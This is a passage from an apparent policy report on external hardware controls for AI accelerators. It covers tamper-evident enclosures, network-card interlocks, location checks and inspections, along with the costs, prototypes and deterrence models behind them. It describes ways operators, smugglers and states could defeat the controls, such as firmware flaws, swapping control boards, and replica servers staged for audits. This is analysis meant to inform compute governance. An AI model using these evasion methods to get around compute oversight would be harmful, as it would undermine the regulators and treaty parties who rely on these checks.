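Many interruptions end with a restart, without anyone opening the server. In Salpekar and colleagues' data, about 55 percent involved a physical part inside the server, such as memory, a PCIe device or a drive. Because some of these had firmware faults, 55 percent is probably an upper estimate for repairs that require opening the server. At that rate, technicians would need to open 16 to 44 servers a day if there were 29 to 80 interruptions.

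An inspector could attend every repair, but weekly visits might be enough. About 110 to 310 servers would break between visits, at most 2.5 percent of the cluster. Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 servers as spares, or nearly 5 percent. An operator with a similar share of spares could leave broken servers sealed until the inspector arrived.

Failures are also concentrated in a few machines. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. Meta traced 37 interruptions from corrupted numbers to seven servers. Most seals could therefore stay closed for a long time, and the operator could retire the worst servers instead of reopening them repeatedly. However, an operator could invent faults to get a seal opened. Petrie and Aarne recommend strict access procedures so that nobody can disguise tampering as maintenance.

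If racks failed at the same rate per accelerator, each sealed rack would need a repair about every one to three months, far more often than in the earlier enclosure example.

Controls must also avoid delaying recovery from failures. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a synchronized job on 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes and restarts that take the full 10, the job trains for eight minutes out of every 18, or 44 percent of the time. If a governance service added one minute to each restart to approve a replacement server, the job would lose another 5.6 percent of its time.

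The verifier could avoid this delay by approving spare servers in advance. A newer training method also helps by letting the other groups of accelerators continue while one group restarts. In Meta's tests, the method cut the stall to three minutes and raised effective training time to 80 percent.

### The inventory comes first

Before anyone installs controls, the verifier needs a complete list of the accelerators. If the list left out 1 percent of the servers, 125 servers with a total of 1,000 accelerators would have no controls. Those accelerators could perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, nearly a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

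Management software can produce a first list of servers, but it finds only machines that the operator has connected and registered. Inspectors would also need to visit the site and check randomly chosen rack positions, storage rooms and repair benches. Sampling only the operator's list would catch listed servers without a control but would miss any unlisted ones. The inspectors could then compare the total number of servers with purchase records and the site's power use.

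Ansari rates physical inspections as deployable now but notes that they take a lot of labor and can't monitor continuously. The list would also go out of date quickly, because 16 to 44 repairs a day could mean about 6,000 to 16,000 updates a year. The verifier would therefore need a record of every part that technicians removed or replaced.

Even a perfect inventory covers only known sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats searching for hidden data centers as a separate task from accounting for the work done in declared ones.

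### What development would cost

Petrie and Aarne's budget of $10 million to $100 million is for a third-party development program and doesn't include equipping a cluster. They divide the work as follows:

| Project | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 |
| Accurate record of each computation | About 24 |
| Software to check the record against the rules | 4–14 or more |

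These add up to between 42 and at least 92 person-years, not counting the work of combining the four parts. At the low staffing estimate, the low budget would provide about $240,000 per person-year. That might cover salaries but would leave little for manufacturing test chips or hiring outside attackers to look for weaknesses. The low end therefore looks optimistic for a new network card.

IFP, a US think tank, proposes a three-year program of about $30 million to build a mature prototype, which companies would then turn into a product. This falls within Petrie and Aarne's range but doesn't independently confirm it, because the proposal draws on the same series of flexHEG reports. The proposal also puts the new hardware on the AI chip itself, so its budget may not apply to a retrofit.

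A demonstration of the site-boundary gateway would be much cheaper. Cankaya and colleagues expect it to take a small team a few months and the parts to cost less than the team's time. It could use one server to handle queries, one gateway built around an FPGA and one server to check the records. A real deployment would need more of the same hardware, plus physical security for the whole site.

### Which prototypes exist

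By late 2026, developers had tested several pieces of an external control, mostly in small experiments:

| System | What exists | Where it has run |
|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG power monitor | Hardware prototype | No production use reported |
| Current probes that recognize training | Working test equipment | Single H200 cards |
| Network-card interlock | Published design | Not built in the published work |
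| Site-boundary gateway | Design and software simulation | No hardware reported |
| Emerald AI's power control | Working software | Trials on clusters of 96 and 256 accelerators |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Commercial product | More than 100,000 data-center GPUs |

Fleet Intelligence is the only system in the table used in production at large scale, but it only sends reports. Emerald AI's software changed the power use of real clusters, though with the operators' cooperation. AWS's Nitro cards and Meta's power caps also run in production, but they carry out the operator's own policies.

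The gateway is at a much earlier stage. Cankaya and colleagues' simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. The traffic in their example of 100,000 accelerators is more than 8,000 times that. Existing equipment performs similar tasks at 100 gigabits per second, so they expect physical security and resistance to attack to be harder to achieve than speed.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends tests by outside attackers and pilot programs with companies that volunteer. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimated that the work would take two to four years, so a project fully funded when they published in April 2025 would have finished between 2027 and 2029, provided integration proved straightforward.

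## Which operators these controls could deter

With enough time, an operator can remove almost any control outside the chip. The control may still be worth installing if removing it is a bad bargain. Petrie and Aarne don't ask for perfect security, only that evasion should cost most actors more than they would gain. In rough terms, evasion is unattractive when:

```
removal cost + chance of detection × penalty > value of ungoverned use
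```

### The test for one GPU and for 10,000

Suppose an ungoverned GPU is worth $40,000 to the operator, roughly the price of the chip. That assumption is reasonable for an operator who can't buy one legally. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024, or about $36,000 to $50,000 each.

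Suppose also that the chance of detection is 35 percent and the penalty is $100,000 per GPU. The operator can remove the control in two ways. Technicians can open each enclosure by hand for $10,000, or engineers can spend $5 million to find a firmware flaw and then unlock each GPU for $10.

| GPUs and method | Removal cost | Expected penalty | Value of ungoverned use | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
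| 1, by hand | $10,000 | $35,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| 1, firmware flaw | $5 million | $35,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| 10,000, by hand | $100 million | $350 million | $400 million | Yes |
| 10,000, firmware flaw | $5.1 million | $350 million | $400 million | No |

Using the firmware flaw to remove the controls isn't worthwhile for an operator with one GPU, but it pays off above about 1,000. A regulator could again deter an operator with 10,000 GPUs by raising the chance of detection to 40 percent. Deterrence would then depend on inspectors and penalties, because the cost of removing the controls would contribute almost nothing.

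The chance of detection also rises with the number of compromised devices. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider testing one in every 1,000 finished devices at the factory. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, the tests would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them.

The same arithmetic applies to inspections in a data center. Suppose inspectors examine one GPU in 1,000, always recognize an opened enclosure, and find all the others once they have found one. Opening enclosures by hand would then be worthwhile for an operator with up to about 356 GPUs, but not with more. In 90 days, that many H100s could perform about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, a ninth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Sampling would therefore deter a secret frontier training run but not small violations. It would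 do much less to deter an operator from using a firmware flaw, which doesn't require breaking a seal.

Deterrence also depends heavily on the chip's value. Sellers in China have asked $425,000 per accelerator for B300 servers, and at that price a $100,000 penalty wouldn't deter even someone who was certain to be caught.

### Careless companies

A careless company has full access to its servers and employs competent technicians, but it doesn't plan to evade the controls. Someone might replace a main board and forget to restore the power cap, or enter the wrong site for a rack. The deterrence test hardly applies, because nobody has weighed the consequences and decided to cheat. The company has little to fear from discovery and would probably prefer an early warning to a fine.

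Almost every control helps a company that means to comply. A BMC agent can report old firmware, a network card can block an unapproved connection, and a location check can reveal a wrong entry in the inventory. For such a company, the controls don't need strong protection against tampering, but they must raise few false alarms, since the company may start ignoring a system that is usually wrong.

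### Companies that cheat covertly

A company that evades domestic law has the same access and may have excellent firmware engineers. But Petrie and Aarne expect the risk of whistleblowers to limit such a plot to a few employees. If inspections are random, the company could tamper with only as many devices as it could plausibly report lost.

They expect it to prefer methods it could explain away, such as using a known firmware flaw, exploiting an ambiguous rule or quietly changing how a cluster is connected. Ansari similarly expects commercial actors to attack firmware and license checks more than the hardware itself.

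Volkswagen's emissions fraud suggests that a company can sometimes keep a secret among more than a handful of people, which is a reason for some caution about relying on whistleblowers. Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of employees took part in technical changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests.

The case also shows the danger of letting a company write the software that reports on it. An agent in BMC firmware or on a DPU that the operator controls could behave correctly during an audit and incorrectly the rest of the time. In an AI version of the fraud, such an agent would not have changed the outcome unless a verifier had to approve the firmware. A location check would have been irrelevant, because the fraud did not involve where the cars were.

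Current probes or network taps that belong to the verifier, together with seals and random inspections, could deter most companies, which stand to lose their licenses, chip supply and reputation. Such devices are the closest data center equivalent to the independent road measurements that helped expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating.

### Smugglers and resellers

A smuggler has unsupervised access to the hardware between delivery and resale, but needs skill in logistics and forgery more than in engineering. The final buyer may have good engineers and can take as long as it likes to get around the controls. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia (C4ADS, 2026). Brokers within reach of US law risk prison, but their customers in China face much less legal risk.

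The Super Micro case shows how such a scheme can get past several checks. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the defendants diverted at least $510 million of servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Some of the replica servers staged for the manufacturer's audit that August were used again for a later government inspection.

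The manufacturer's own staff had been suspicious. According to the indictment, as summarized in Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the compliance team put shipments on hold. Two defendants allegedly worked to lift the holds. One of them allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to show that the buyer had enough data-center space. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment's allegation that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the government inspection.

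One of the three men, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The allegations against the other two remain unproven.

Any check that required a response from working electronics would have exposed the replicas. A BMC agent or a DPU would have worked at first, because the replicas could not have sent reports. But a smuggler who expected this could move the real control boards or network cards into the replicas and sell the servers with substitutes. A reply signed by the accelerator is much harder to produce in a warehouse that has no accelerators. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest checking serial numbers first and then requiring a powered-on chip to prove its identity.

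Ordinary location checks work only after someone has installed the chips and connected them to a network, so they don't cover servers that are supposedly in storage, as these were. A rule could close this gap by setting a deadline for the first signed reply. With a limit of 30 days after delivery, servers delivered by mid-May would have been overdue by mid-June, about two months before the manufacturer's audit.

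The warning would also have to go to someone independent. If it had gone only to the manufacturer, the defendants might have dealt with it as they allegedly dealt with the compliance holds. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, recommends that a certified third party run the system and that a single body keep track of where each chip should be, even after several resales.

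The GB300 rack that Bloomberg traced from a Chinese data center to Gigabyte is a harder case. The rack was presumably real and working, so its new owner could have reset a BMC agent or replaced a DPU. A location check would probably have gone unanswered. With a good registry, investigators could have learned from the missing reply which sale to examine, but not where the rack had gone.

CNAS (2025), a US think tank, made a similar argument for location checks, which could identify smuggled devices and the exporters involved. CSET agrees that the checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but finds serious shortcomings and wants physical inspections to follow up. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers that measure the delays would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. These costs are low if the checks expose even one large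 diversion.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose picking chips at random and requiring their owners to send them to a US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. They argue that this would add little work, since one supercomputing center already replaces about 0.45 percent of its A100s and H100s each year. CSET considers location checks more robust than mail-in inspections. Sending in one accelerator from an NVL72 would also be awkward, because it shares a circuit board with other chips.

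Neither method covers goods in transit. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. The trackers could reveal a diversion before anyone turns on a server, but investigators use them only on shipments they already suspect.

### States that cheat covertly on a treaty

A state can give the same task to hundreds of specialists. It controls the site and can keep witnesses away. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might also help design the control and steer the designers toward a hidden weakness, such as an enclosure that a particular laser can defeat.

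Large-scale tampering is risky for such a state, even if it knows how to do it, because its rivals might abandon the treaty too if they found out. Ansari argues that states can probe or edit individual chips in a laboratory but can't do this economically to thousands. Ansari is more worried about a backdoor added during design or production, because it could affect an entire production run.

A BMC agent or governance network card is weak evidence against this adversary unless inspectors can examine it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices log every period without power, which the owner would then have to explain. Failed devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction.

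These controls cover only declared sites. Avellar and Grunewald point to Iraq, where nuclear inspectors missed a secret weapons program partly because they relied heavily on checking known facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later began considering a much wider range of information about each state. An AI treaty would similarly need intelligence agencies to look for hidden data centers, because BMC agents cannot find them.

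Fines mean little to a state, so Aarne and Petrie use a different version of the deterrence test. They give continued cooperation a value of 1 and treat losing an AI race as worth nothing. Cheating is unattractive when:

```
value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first cheater wins < 1
```

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and an unrestricted race has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a state would need at least a 74 percent chance of winning for cheating to make sense. If winning is worth twice as much, the threshold falls to 56 percent. Fast detection could keep the cheater's chance close to 50 percent by giving its rival time to respond.

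The agreement could therefore be stable, but only by a small margin if a state badly wants to win. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model may understate the temptation to cheat, because it treats defeat by a rival as equal to a catastrophe such as nuclear war.

### States that break a treaty openly

A state that has decided to leave a treaty no longer fears discovery. It can expel the inspectors and put thousands of experts to work on defeating the controls. At 15 minutes per part, 1,000 technicians could replace the control boards in 12,500 servers with about three hours of work each, and all 100,000 training-network cards with about 25 hours each.

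If the regulator stops issuing licenses, a control that fails closed might stop the servers until technicians remove the control. An electricity company's power limit would not stop a state that can order the company to lift it. The other parties would get a clear warning when thousands of devices stopped reporting at once, but the accelerators would soon be working again.

A control could do more if the accelerator's own firmware required a token at regular intervals, or if an enclosure disabled the chip when someone opened it. Even then, the state might find a firmware flaw that worked on every accelerator it owned.

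Aarne and Petrie note that such a flaw could be especially dangerous under a system that enforces rules automatically. The state that found it would have unrestricted chips while its rivals' chips were still restricted. This risk might make other states less willing to join.

### Controls against operators

The table assumes that the verifier approves the firmware for the BMC agent and the network card. It also assumes that inspectors have access to declared sites, except in the last column.

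| Control | Careless company | Company cheating covertly | Smuggler or reseller | State cheating covertly | State breaking a treaty openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMC agent | Strong | Useful with inspections | Weak, because the buyer can replace it | Weak without frequent inspections | Warning only |
| Control on a network card or DPU | Strong | Useful against large jobs | Weak, because the buyer can replace it | Useful inside a sealed rack | Warning only |
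| Power limit outside the server | Strong | Useful if the site has no hidden generators | None after resale | Weak | None |
| Verifier's current probe or network tap | Useful | Strong at declared sites | None after resale | Useful with seals | Warning only |
| Location check signed by the accelerator | Strong | Little, unless chips move | Useful for finding missing chips | Useful for finding missing chips | Warning only |
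| Tamper-evident enclosure with random inspections | Useful | Strong | Useful before resale | Strong at declared sites, except against firmware flaws | Warning only |
| Enclosure that disables an opened chip | More than necessary | Strong | Strong if the chip needs a license | Strong unless the state finds a flaw | May stop some accelerators |

### Is tamper evidence enough?

Ansari argues that governance hardware should meet the standard used in nuclear safeguards, where a state that tampers leaves evidence for inspectors. On this view, a control can fail against some attacks as long as it makes evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and smugglers, and detectable when a state does it. Ansari's best argument is that physical attacks on chips are slow, so a state couldn't modify thousands without a large operation that others might discover.

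There is also a political argument for this standard. A seal can't be used to shut down servers remotely, so it avoids the objection to controls that can. The IAEA likewise works with its members' consent and can't switch off their reactors from afar.

Petrie and Aarne agree that tamper evidence is enough to verify that a state has kept its promises, but not to enforce promises about the future, because a state could disable the control when it no longer wanted to comply. The other parties would learn from the broken seal that the agreement had failed, but the state would still have all its accelerators. Petrie and Aarne add that if an agreement based only on verification collapsed, each side would have a large stock of unrestricted chips that it could immediately use for banned work.

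Ansari's argument is weaker for controls outside the chip, because editing a chip requires a specialized laboratory, while removing a network card takes a technician perhaps 15 minutes. Because this attack is so easy, a tamper-evident external control depends mainly on how soon someone notices the tampering. Petrie and Aarne are right that such a control can't hold a state to an agreement it has openly rejected, and no external control that works without the chipmaker's help is likely to do so.

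Whether these controls deter an operator that wants to appear compliant depends on the inspections. If inspectors can arrive without notice, choose which servers to examine and turn them on, tamper evidence may be enough to deter both companies and states from physical tampering at declared sites. The Super Micro case shows why those conditions matter, since the defendants allegedly had time to prepare the warehouse and influence over the choice of auditor. An inspector who counted boxes and read serial numbers might have found nothing wrong.

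If a state refuses entry, the other parties need no further evidence that something is wrong, but they may have little time to respond. At 40 percent of capacity, 100,000 H100s would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about three days and reach 10^26 in about a month.
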